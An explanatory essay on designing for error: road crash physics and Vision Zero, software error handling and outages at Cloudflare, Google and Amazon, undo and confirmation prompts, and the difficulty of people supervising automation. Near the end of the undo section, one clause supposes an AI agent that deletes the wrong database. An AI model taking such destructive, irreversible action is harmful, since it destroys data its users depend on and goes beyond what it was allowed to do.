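For the first half of the twentieth century, safety campaigners concentrated on drivers. They wanted better education and stricter policing, and blamed crashes on "the nut behind the wheel". Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, was more interested in what people hit. In 1942 he published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet, often because they landed on something that gave way. A longer stop is a gentler one:

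Average deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × stopping distance)

In a crash at 50 km/h, someone held by a seat belt while the front of the car crumples might stop over 60 centimetres, decelerating at about 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Someone without a belt who stops against the dashboard in 5 centimetres decelerates at nearly 200 times the acceleration of gravity. Carmakers use crumpling fronts, belts and airbags to lengthen the distance over which people stop. US regulators began to set crash-safety standards after Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966.

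Highway engineers applied similar reasoning to the roadside. Kenneth Stonex found at General Motors' test track that about 80% of cars that left the road came to rest or recovered within 30 feet. In the 1960s, US highway officials adopted 30 feet as a guide for clearing trees, poles and ditches beside fast roads. If a sign had to stay, engineers mounted it on a breakaway post, which has a joint that shears when a car hits it. They put up barriers in front of hazards they could not remove. A barrier makes sense only if hitting it does less harm than hitting what is behind it.

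These roads had a weakness. Wide lanes, gentle bends and open verges encourage people to drive faster, and a faster crash does more harm.

### Vision Zero and the Safe System

In 1995 a group of experts at the Swedish Road Administration, led by Claes Tingvall, drew up Vision Zero, and parliament adopted it in October 1997. *Vision Zero* (Eveby and Håkansson, 2024) describes the policy as starting from the ethical position that nobody should be killed or suffer lifelong injury in road traffic. The people who plan and build roads and vehicles must expect mistakes and protect road users from the consequences, but they do not have to prevent every crash. The better the protection, the higher the speed they can allow.

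This approach is more widely known as the Safe System, and the Netherlands had begun to develop it separately in 1992. Aarts (2023), in *Road Safety Thematic Report*, writes that it treats people as both fallible and physically vulnerable, and combines several protections so that one still works if another fails. For example, if a drowsy driver drifts out of lane, a rumble strip might wake them. If that fails, a barrier might stop the car and a seat belt might hold the driver in place. Aarts adds that some governments have adopted only the slogan and mainly urge people to behave better.

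### Speed and injury

The energy a crash has to absorb grows with the square of speed, because kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared. The table compares three speeds for a 1,500-kilogram car.

| | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy (kilojoules) | 52 | 145 | 284 |
| Energy compared with 30 km/h | 1 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Fall that produces the same speed (metres) | 3.5 | 9.8 | 19.3 |
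| Estimated chance that a pedestrian dies | 5% | 29% | about 75% |

The last row comes from *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which combined 15 studies of 36,138 pedestrians hit by the fronts of vehicles. Each extra km/h raised the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by about 11%. An extra 20 km/h multiplies the odds by about eight, so the risk rises much faster than the energy.

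The absolute risks are less certain than the increase with speed. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, gives a survival rate of 85% at 50 km/h, which implies a risk of death about half the figure in the table. Estimates depend heavily on which crashes researchers collect. Suppose cars hit 100 pedestrians at 50 km/h and 15 die. A study that includes every death but only half of the survivors would put the risk at 26%. Hussain and colleagues looked at studies that had corrected for this bias, and the odds ratio fell only slightly. But such sampling raises the estimated risk at every speed and barely changes the odds ratio, so their check could not rule out that the absolute risks are overestimated.

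Serious injuries matter as well as deaths. Monfort and Mueller (2025) analysed 202 recent crashes in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*. According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, a pedestrian hit by a car of median height has a 9% risk of serious injury at 15 mph (24 km/h) and a 52% risk at 35 mph (56 km/h). The risk rises more steeply with speed for a median-height pickup. The sample is small, but it reflects the vehicles now on US roads.

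All these figures are for the speed at impact, and braking in time can reduce that speed or prevent the collision. Suppose a child steps out 13.5 metres ahead of a car, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². From 30 km/h, the car stops after 13.3 metres. From 50 km/h, it travels 13.9 metres before the driver starts braking, so it hits the child at 50 km/h.

### Speed limits for each kind of collision

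In 1999 Tingvall and Narelle Haworth proposed a maximum speed for each kind of collision possible on a road. Researchers have since proposed both higher and lower speeds. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), by the British charity Road Safety Foundation, sets speeds at which no more than about 10% of collisions should kill or seriously injure someone. *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, by Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, assumes that every vehicle involved was built in 2030 or later. The table gives all speeds in km/h.

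| Possible collision | Tingvall and Haworth | Road Safety Foundation | Rizzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 | 32, or 16 where there are many pedestrians | 40 on mixed streets, 5 to 7 in pedestrian areas |
| Side impact at a junction | 50 | 48 between cars, 32 with lorries | 40 to 60 |
| Head-on | 70 | 48 between cars, 32 with lorries | 50 to 80 |
| None of these, because barriers and layout prevent them | 100 or more | Existing speeds, with protected roadsides | 100 or more |

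Lorries lower the limit because injury depends mainly on how much a vehicle's velocity changes in the crash. When two identical cars meet head-on at 50 km/h, each goes from 50 km/h to zero. When a 1.5-tonne car meets a 40-tonne lorry head-on, both at 50 km/h, the lorry barely slows and pushes the car backwards, so the car's velocity changes by about 96 km/h.

The older figures were published with little supporting data. The Road Safety Foundation notes that the risk curves usually cited for them cover only deaths, and that nobody knows whether the car occupants in the data wore seat belts. Newer studies also disagree with each other. One that the foundation reviews puts the 10% threshold for a head-on crash at a speed change of 30 km/h, and another, based on well-protected modern cars, puts it at 70 to 75 km/h. The foundation's limits are therefore based on a panel's judgement, and the one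 for head-on crashes between cars looks cautious for a new car and reasonable for an old one.

Rizzi and colleagues also relied on expert consensus. Their figure of 40 km/h for city streets depends on the assumptions that cars brake automatically, that parked vehicles do not block the sensors, and that drivers cannot override a system that slows the car when its sensors cannot detect far enough ahead. They set the acceptable speed for hitting a pedestrian at zero, because even a low-speed impact can throw someone onto the road.

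### 2+1 roads and rumble strips

In the 1990s Sweden had about 3,700 km of wide two-lane roads and similar expressways. Almost 100 people died on them each year, according to VTI's *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers*. In 1998 the road agency began converting them to "2+1" roads, which have three lanes. The middle lane gives each direction in turn a place to overtake, and a barrier, usually of steel cable, separates the two directions. The new layout often fits on the existing tarmac.

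Vadeby (2016), in *Traffic safety effects of narrow 2+1 roads with median barrier in Sweden*, evaluated a later version on roads only 9 to 10 metres wide. She compared crashes before and after the conversion and used a control group to adjust for general trends and traffic. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 50%, and by 63% on the stretches between junctions. Injury crashes fell by only 21%, but deaths and serious injuries per injury crash fell by 38%, so most of the gain came from milder crashes. Road agencies tend to rebuild roads after unusually bad years, when crashes would have fallen anyway, but correcting for this made little difference.

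Drivers hit the barriers often. Wengelin (2011) gives 0.3 barrier crashes per million vehicle-kilometres, or about one per kilometre per year on a road with 10,000 vehicles a day. Most of these crashes injure nobody. Motorcyclists feared that the cables would be deadly, but Trafikverket (2019), the Swedish Transport Administration, reports that their risk of death or serious injury fell by 40 to 50% on these roads.

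Rumble strips, rows of grooves that make a car shake when it drifts, help prevent crashes but do not protect a driver who fails to respond. Trafikverket credits centre-line strips with cutting crashes by up to 15%, but gives no study design. In 2009 Torbic and colleagues, working for US state highway agencies, estimated that centre-line strips on rural two-lane roads cut all crashes by 9%, and injury crashes between vehicles travelling in opposite directions by 44%. The strips are cheap enough to use on roads with too little traffic to justify a barrier.

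### Swedish road deaths

Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997. In 2025 it had 203, the fewest since the Second World War, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* gives Sweden's rate as 20 deaths per million inhabitants, the lowest it lists, followed by Denmark's at 23.

It is hard to say how much of the fall Vision Zero caused. Between 1997 and 2023, deaths fell by 58% in Sweden and by 55% in Great Britain, which had no national Vision Zero policy. Both countries gained from safer cars and better emergency care, and Britain also built roundabouts and lowered speeds. Evaluations of particular measures are therefore better evidence than the national trend. Aarts reports that researchers estimated a package of such measures in the Netherlands had reduced deaths in 2007 by 30% compared with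 what they would otherwise have been, with benefits two to four times the costs.

Progress has also slowed. Sweden had 204 road deaths in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic, and 203 in 2025. The interim target in Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) is at most 133 deaths in 2030, which would require a fall of about 8% a year. Median barriers can contribute little to that reduction, because nearly half of those who died in 2025 were outside a car, lorry or bus, and only 11 of the 25 cyclists killed had collided with a motor vehicle.

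### The argument for shared responsibility

Supporters of Vision Zero hold that designers share responsibility for crashes that road users cause. Their argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary errors are predictable.
2. Exhortation does not remove them.
3. Designers can reduce the harm at acceptable cost.
4. People who can foresee a harm and reduce it at acceptable cost share responsibility for it.

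The first premise is true of populations. Nobody could have predicted which driver would next drift across the centre line of a wide Swedish road, but the agency could expect almost 100 deaths on such roads the following year. Many crashes involve violations such as speeding or drink-driving, which are just as predictable.

Seat belts provide the best evidence for the second point. Eveby and Håkansson report that in the mid-1990s only 40% of car occupants killed in Sweden had been wearing one. Most people who didn't wear belts already approved of them, so researchers expected more information to have little effect. A later study found that 97.5% of drivers wore belts in cars with a seat-belt reminder, compared with 85.8% in cars without one. Ker and colleagues' Cochrane review of randomised trials found no good evidence that educating licensed drivers prevents crashes. Enforcement does work,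 however, as the effect of US belt laws showed. The fallibility of drivers is a reason to do more than lecture them, but it isn't a reason to abandon police enforcement.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the measure. Wengelin's slides give a cost of 200 to 300 euros per metre for a 2+1 conversion and a 70 to 80% fall in deaths. Converting all 3,700 km would therefore cost roughly €740 million to €1.1 billion. Cutting 100 deaths a year by 70% would save 1,400 lives over 20 years, at about €500,000 to €800,000 each, not counting maintenance or the injuries avoided. Transport agencies in rich countries usually accept at least €2 million per life saved. The same barrier on a road with a tenth of the traffic would cost perhaps ten times as much per life saved and might not be worth building.

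The fourth premise is a moral claim that most people already accept in other settings. A landlord who knows that tenants trip on a broken stair is partly responsible for the next fall, even if the tenant was looking at a phone. This kind of shared responsibility doesn't imply shared legal liability. Sweden considered making its road designers formally responsible but decided against it.

### Whether zero is a sensible target

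Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, objected in 1999 that trying to eliminate one cause of death could take so much money from other uses that more people would die overall. This is a good objection to using zero deaths as a rule for spending. If €10 million would prevent one death at a quiet junction or about 15 if spent on median barriers, an agency that chose the junction would let about 14 more people die.

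Supporters reply that a goal can be useful without being fully achievable, as with the abolition of slavery, and that compromises can come after the goal instead of being built into it. Tingvall's formulation also lets planners skip a measure if a more cost-effective one would save the same lives. In practice, Sweden compromises by allowing 80 km/h on roads without a median barrier, although Tingvall and Haworth's figure for roads where head-on crashes are possible was 70 km/h. Zero seems defensible as a direction, as long as agencies still use costs to decide what to do next.

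Another objection is that drivers will feel less responsible if the state takes responsibility for their mistakes. Swedish policy still requires road users to obey the rules, and a drunk driver is no less guilty because an engineer should have put up a barrier. The objection is more plausible as a prediction about behaviour, since a device that brakes and steers throughout the trip may make drivers less attentive, though one that only checks whether the driver is sober leaves the driving as demanding as before.

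### Whether drivers take the safety back

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety standards had not reduced road deaths. He estimated that drivers who felt better protected drove more dangerously, and that extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, arguing in his theory of risk homeostasis that people have a level of risk they are willing to accept and adjust their behaviour to return to it, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

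Wilde's favourite evidence came from a Munich taxi company in the early 1980s. Some of its taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let drivers steer while braking hard, and the others were otherwise identical. Over three years the taxis had 747 accidents, and those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant. Observers posing as ordinary passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and left less room ahead.

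Later evidence on anti-lock brakes partly supports him. Kahane and Dang of NHTSA reported in 2009 that the brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes, but reduced non-fatal crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks. Possible reasons for the lack of improvement in fatal crashes are that drivers took more risks, or that panicking drivers who could now steer while braking steered off the road.

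Drivers seem to compensate little for other measures. A 2003 study of US seat-belt laws by Cohen and Einav found that belts saved occupants' lives and found no significant sign that belted drivers endangered other people. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by about half. Neither result should have been possible if people always returned to the same level of risk.

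James Hedlund's 2000 review offers a better rule for when people compensate for a safety measure by taking more risks. They are more likely to do so if they notice the measure, if it affects them directly, if they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and if they are free to change it. A taxi driver paid by the trip feels better brakes and gains from driving faster, but hardly notices a stronger door beam, so is more likely to compensate for the brakes.

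Median barriers are a good test of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when better protected, because drivers can see the barriers and the authorities gave up some of the safety gain by raising speed limits. On almost all the roads Vadeby studied, the limit rose from 90 to 100 km/h after the barriers were added, and deaths and serious injuries still halved. By a common rule of thumb, road deaths rise with the fourth power of average speed, so drivers would have to go about 19% faster to offset a halving of deaths. Few safety measures make people speed up that much. Clearing trees from the side of a winding road is probably more likely to cause risk compensation, since it makes higher speeds feel comfortable and does nothing to protect people in the oncoming lane.

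## Error handling in software

A crash barrier can make a collision milder but cannot reverse it. Software can often reverse an error or recover from it, because most of what it changes is data, and a program can keep a copy of the old data or repeat a step that failed. But software errors can also spread much further than a driver's error, which harms the people nearby. An administrator's mistake can reach every machine on a worldwide network within seconds. Programmers therefore have to plan for users who type the wrong thing, for machines and connections that break, and for their own mistakes.

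### The basic methods

Input validation means checking data before using it. A booking site can refuse 31 April, because no such date exists. It should not refuse a phone number that contains spaces, because it can remove them. A date such as 03/04/2027 is harder, because it means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. If the site guessed, it would book some people on the wrong day, so it should offer a calendar instead.

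When code cannot finish its job, it can raise an exception, a signal that interrupts the program and passes control to a handler written for that kind of failure. If a file is missing, for example, the handler might ask the user to pick another one. Software that detects a problem also needs to explain it to the operator, which the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine failed to do when it displayed only "Malfunction 54".

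A machine that has lost its connection usually sends no signal. Programs therefore use a timeout, a limit on how long they wait for a reply, and then often retry. Retrying too quickly can keep a server from recovering. If 10,000 phones lose contact with a server and each retries every second, the server faces 10,000 requests a second while it restarts. Programmers therefore make the delays grow, for example to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and add a random amount so that the phones do not all retry together. If the 10,000 retries are spread over 16 seconds, the server receives about 625 requests a second. Retries also multiply when several programs handle the same request. If an app, a web server and a database program each make up to three attempts, one tap on a screen can cause 27 requests to the database.

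Programmers guard against their own errors with staged release. They give a new version to a small share of users, watch for problems and then widen the release. If errors rise, they roll back to the previous version. Undo similarly lets ordinary users reverse their own mistakes.

### A payment whose reply is lost

Suppose a customer buys a €40 ticket online. The shop's server sends a request to Stripe, a payments company, to charge the card. Stripe charges it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. After ten seconds the request times out, and the shop cannot tell whether it ever reached Stripe. If the shop retries, the customer may pay €80. If it gives up, the customer may have paid for a ticket that the shop never issues.

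The difficulty is that charging a card is not idempotent. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, and turning it up by one degree is not. An idempotency key gives a payment the same property:

1. The shop creates a unique key, such as "order-7315", saves it and sends it with the request.
2. Stripe charges €40 and stores the result under that key.
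3. The reply gets lost, so the shop sends the same request with the same key.
4. Stripe finds the key and returns the stored result without charging the card again.

If the first request had never arrived, Stripe would not find the key and would charge the card. The shop can therefore retry without knowing whether the first request arrived. For a shop that handles 100,000 payments a month and loses one reply in 4,000, the key prevents about 25 double charges a month.

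The key has to identify the purchase, because a new key for each retry would give no protection. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* suggests deriving it from something like the shopping cart's number, which also prevents a second charge when a customer clicks "Pay" twice. If the same key arrives with a different amount, Stripe returns an error.

Stripe uses idempotency keys to recognize repeated requests, but in the first version of its API it may delete them after 24 hours, so a retry two days later could charge the card again. It tells shops to stop retrying after a day and find out what happened. If Stripe returns an internal error, the charge may still have gone through. Retrying with the same key only returns the same error, so the shop has to look up the payment.

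### How badly handled errors cause the worst failures

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined what happens when error handling goes wrong. They randomly sampled 198 severe failures, about 40 from each of five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines. Two researchers investigated each failure separately before agreeing on its cause. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

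These programs are supposed to survive the loss of a machine. Yet in 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. This happened in only 25% of the other failures.

| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Handler ignored the error or only recorded it in a log | 25% |
| Handler shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
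| Handler contained an unfinished note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| Handler was wrong in a way that running it once would reveal | 23% |
| Handler had a more complex fault | 34% |
| Error handling was not to blame | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58%, the share that simple tests or a careful reading of the code could have caught. One "TODO" left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines, and a user complained about having to log in to each one. In another program, a programmer left a handler empty with the comment "Will never happen", but the error could happen when a number grew too large for the computer to store, and it could have caused data loss.

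Yuan and colleagues also wrote a checker that looks only for the first three patterns. In nine systems it found 500 bugs and bad practices, with 115 false alarms. They reported 171 of its findings to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. When they ran the checker on its own code, it found five empty handlers.

The 92% is less surprising than it looks, because almost any fault that brings down a system built to recover from faults has to get past the recovery code first. The 58% is more useful because it shows how elementary most of the errors were. Both figures come from 48 cases, 21 of them from one program. With a sample of that size, the true share behind the 92% could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. Like Fitts and Jones, the researchers saw only the errors that caused trouble, so they could not say how often handlers work.

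Later research has looked at narrower causes of failure. In 2018 Alquraan and colleagues studied 136 failures in 25 distributed systems that began when a network fault cut some machines off from others. Most were catastrophic, and cutting off a single machine was usually enough to trigger them. But many came from flaws in the basic design, which testing error handlers one by one would not fix. In 2024 Stoica and colleagues studied faulty retries and found that existing tests could expose many of them if testers made operations fail during the tests.

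### Three outages

Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites. One of its services scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a list of traits that a database query rebuilds every few minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), administrators changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025. The change gave the query access to a second copy of the tables, and it began listing traits more than once.

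The software allowed up to 200 traits, far more than the 60 or so in use, but the new list exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled, but the list must have more than tripled to pass 200.) The code checked the limit and correctly returned an error. The next instruction, `unwrap()`, extracts the result of an operation, but stops the program if the operation returned an error. No one had written code to handle the error, so the program that routes traffic crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to many websites saw error pages. Yuan and colleagues described this kind of fault, and a test with 201 traits would have revealed it.

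The cause was hard to find because the permissions change was reaching the database gradually. Each rebuild produced a good or a bad list depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to fail at the same time. The engineers restored an old list by 14:30, and everything worked normally by 17:06.

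Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains why the bad list spread so far. The company released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes, including this list, to the whole network within seconds. On 5 December another configuration change broke 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

Google used a staged release before its outage of 12 June 2025, but the release missed the fault, according to Google's report, which is reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May engineers added new checks to the program that approves requests to Google's cloud services, and released the update region by region. Nothing in the live data used the new checks, so the faulty code never ran. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the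 program crashed everywhere.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and turned off the checks within 40 minutes, using a switch built for that purpose. But in the larger regions, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the outage of Amazon's S3 storage service on 28 February 2017 began when an employee, following a standard procedure to remove a few servers from the billing system, entered one part of the command incorrectly. The tool removed many more servers than intended, including some that kept track of where every stored file was. Two systems had to restart completely, which they had not done in the larger regions for years. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal.

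| Outage | Missing guards | Changes made or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Handler for an oversized list; staged release of configuration | Staged release with automatic rollback; a ban on `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts |
| Google, 2025 | Handler for blank fields; a way to turn on new checks gradually; random delays between restarts | Gradual copying of data; new features off by default; growing, random delays |
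| Amazon S3, 2017 | Limit on how many servers one command could remove | Slower removal; a block on going below a system's minimum capacity |

In all three cases, the failure also disrupted the tools for dealing with it. Amazon could not update its status page for two hours because the page's editing tool depended on S3. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had taken down its status system too. Many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used one of Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026.

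These accounts come from the companies themselves. They are probably reliable about causes, since they are specific and embarrassing, but they are weaker evidence that the remedies work. Remedies can also bring their own risks, as when Cloudflare caused another outage in February 2026 while replacing a manual procedure with a safer automatic one.

### Stopping or carrying on

A program that fails fast stops as soon as it detects something wrong, which keeps the error from spreading and makes someone notice it. A program that degrades gracefully keeps running with reduced function. Which is safer depends on whether a wrong result would do more harm than no result. If a bank's program finds that its debits and credits don't match, it should stop, because every further entry may be wrong and harder to correct. If an online shop's product recommendations fail, the shop should leave them out and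 keep selling.

Two versions of Cloudflare's software received the oversized list in November 2025, and both handled it badly. The new version stopped and took the websites down with it. The old one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots turned away real visitors. It would have been better to keep using the previous list, which Cloudflare now does where it can. If no earlier version is available, its engineers have decided in advance whether each service should "fail open", letting traffic through without the check, or "fail closed" and refuse it. A bot filter should fail open, since a few more bots do less harm than a website that is down, but a password check should fail closed, because failing open would let anyone in.

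A program that falls back on old data after a failure can cause harm if the data needs to be current. A day-old list of bot traits is nearly as good as a new one, but a day-old list of stolen cards omits the latest thefts, so thieves can keep using those cards. Continuing to run can also hide the fault, as the Therac-20's fuses hid its software bug for years, so a program that keeps running after a failure should alert someone.

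Programmers who use Erlang, a language that Ericsson developed in the 1980s for telephone exchanges, combine the two approaches. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory, perhaps one for each phone call. Programmers write code for the errors they know how to correct and let the process crash on any others. Another process, the supervisor, detects the crash and starts a fresh copy in a known good state. If each call has its own process, a crash disconnects only one caller. If a process keeps crashing, its supervisor stops too, and a supervisor above it restarts a larger part of the system.

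Restarting works when the cause of the failure is gone by the time the new process starts. The computer scientist Jim Gray reported in 1985 that, of 132 software faults in one part of the Tandem operating system, only one recurred when a backup process took over. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures they studied were certain to happen given the right sequence of events. This is compatible with Gray's finding because most of those failures needed two or more events in a particular order, and a restart often breaks the sequence. Restarting does not help if the bad data is still there. In June 2025, Google's program kept restarting, reading the same blank fields and crashing.

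### The robustness principle

Programs that exchange data over the internet also need a way to handle messages that break the rules. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, advised that a program should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". This became known as the robustness principle, or Postel's law.

One reason for leniency is that people might interpret the standard differently, as Postel admitted in the sentence before his advice. If every program had rejected every message that did not match its own programmer's reading, many early machines could not have communicated. Leniency also helped beginners publish web pages without mastering the rules, because browsers displayed pages with missing or misplaced tags.

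The argument against accepting faulty input is that the errors become permanent. Suppose program A sends slightly faulty messages and program B accepts them. A's programmer never hears of the fault. If someone then writes program C to follow the standard strictly, C rejects A's messages, and users blame C. C's programmer then has to accept the fault too, and so do later programmers.

In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) describe a case from TLS, the system that encrypts web connections. Some widely used servers closed the connection when a message ended with an empty field, although the standard allowed this, so the makers of other programs had to arrange their messages to avoid ending with one. Thomson and Schinazi argue that a community of programs tends to become either strict or lenient, because a new program has to match what existing ones accept.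 They recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which programs reject faulty messages with a clear error so that the sender's programmer finds out early.

They reject only the part of the principle that lets programs silently accept input the standard does not cover, or guess what the sender meant. Programs must still survive defects and attacks. Their advice depends on people being able to update the software. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, approved the document by a broad but not unanimous majority, because some engineers doubted that it applied in every situation.

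The strongest remaining argument for leniency is that some devices will never be updated. A strict server could cut off a ten-year-old television whose owner can do nothing about it. For most other software, the best solution seems to be a standard that specifies how to handle faulty messages. For example, the older rule for routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, required a router to drop its whole connection with a neighbour after one invalid route update. Many routers instead ignored only the affected route, and in 2015 a new standard adopted that practice and defined it precisely, so that routers degrade gracefully in the same way everywhere.

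Guessing at unclear input is especially risky when the action is destructive. Tuber and Trumic's *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* describes a new cleanup program that was supposed to request only the blocks of internet addresses that customers wanted removed, but sent the name of the filter without a value. The receiving program treated the blank as no filter at all and returned every block, and the cleanup program began deleting them. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks by the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, and some customers' services became unreachable. The receiving program could have safely returned an error saying that the filter needed a value.

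### Undo and confirmation prompts

Users sometimes delete the wrong files, and designers usually protect them with either a prompt ("Are you sure?") or a way to undo the deletion. Suppose someone deletes 1,000 files a year, ten of them by mistake. At two seconds each, prompts take about 33 minutes a year. If the person clicks "yes" from habit nine times out of ten, the prompts save one file. A recycle bin that keeps files for 30 days adds no time to the 990 correct deletions, and the person can recover any file they notice is missing within those 30 days.

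Undo also works for a wider range of errors. A prompt rarely catches a mistake, as the Hawaii missile alert suggests, but undo lets people change their minds after they see the result. The designer Aza Raskin argued for undo in a 2007 article, *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*.

Software cannot take back the effects of some actions, such as sending an email that someone has since read or a missile alert that has reached a million phones. A short delay before sending can sometimes give the user a chance to cancel. Gmail holds each message for a few seconds, or up to 30 if the user chooses, and lets the sender cancel it. That is long enough to notice a missing attachment but too short to reconsider an angry message. Undo can also conflict with privacy, since a person who deletes a photo on a shared tablet may not want it to stay in a bin for a month.

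Confirmation prompts are still useful for actions that are rare and irreversible. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, makes users type a project's name before deleting it, much as the hospital trial made doctors type a patient's initials. It also lets users restore many deleted projects within 90 days.

Administrators need undo at least as much as other users, and rollback does not always provide it. Tuber and Trumic report that in the February 2026 outage, Cloudflare needed over four hours to restore everything after stopping the cleanup program. Many customers could switch their addresses back on themselves, but for about 300 blocks of addresses, the program had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to restore these settings on every machine. Cloudflare plans to keep snapshots of working settings and to halt any process that withdraws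 addresses unusually fast. A simpler safeguard is to mark data as deleted and erase it only days later, which also protects against an AI agent that deletes the wrong database.

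## People who supervise automation or rely on AI advice

Undo lets people correct an error after they have seen its result. Someone who supervises automation may have only seconds to notice an error while the machine is making it, after months in which nothing went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this job is so hard. She was a psychologist writing mainly about industrial control rooms, and her argument runs roughly like this:

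1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which are usually the routine ones, and leave the operator whatever remains.
2. The operator now has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
3. People are bad at watching for things that almost never happen.
4. Skill at running the process, and knowledge of how it works, fade without practice.
5. Automation tends to fail when something unusual is going on, which calls for more skill than normal.
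6. Therefore the better the automation works, the less prepared the operator is when it fails.

### Losing the skill to take over

Experienced process operators who move a plant to a new setting make few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years only watching an automated plant may control it like a beginner. This operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own correction.

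Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Operators responding to a sudden failure don't have that time unless the designer provides it, as under the 30-minute rule for reactors.

Doctors may lose skills in the same way. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study doesn't prove that using AI caused the drop, because the patients or the workload may also have changed, but the result is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

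Her first premise is the weakest, because designers also automate things that people do badly, such as landing in thick fog. Her conclusion is also easy to misread as a case against automation. Suppose people who run a process by hand cause one accident in 1,000 operations. An automatic system fails once in 100,000 operations, and its out-of-practice supervisor deals with only half of the failures. That leaves one accident in 200,000 operations, so the process is 200 times safer even with an unreliable supervisor. But a designer who assumed that the supervisor would miss only one failure in ten would have predicted one accident in a million, a fifth of the actual rate. Boeing made a similar but larger error on the 737 MAX.

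Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also pointed out that companies train operators to follow written procedures but, because these cannot cover every fault, also rely on them to think for themselves. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the whole field, arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their procedures and automatic systems would work without it.

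### Vigilance and automation bias

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, and 26 to 28% in each of the next three. They still caught nearly three-quarters in the second hour, so Bainbridge went too far in citing Mackworth for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But the volunteers could expect a double jump every few minutes, whereas the supervisor of a good automatic system may wait months for a failure.

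Designers usually add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge wrote that making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully, though an alert about the fault would meet most of her objection.

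Operators may also trust the automation over their own instruments. Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine, or to miss a problem because the machine has not reported it. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. Students with an automatic aid responded to 59% of the events it did not report, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed about 65% of them, even though the gauges contradicted the aid and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

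Telling operators to check the machine may also make little sense. Companies often install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then ask the operator to confirm its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable overall, but cannot verify each one as it happens.

### Cars that the driver has to watch

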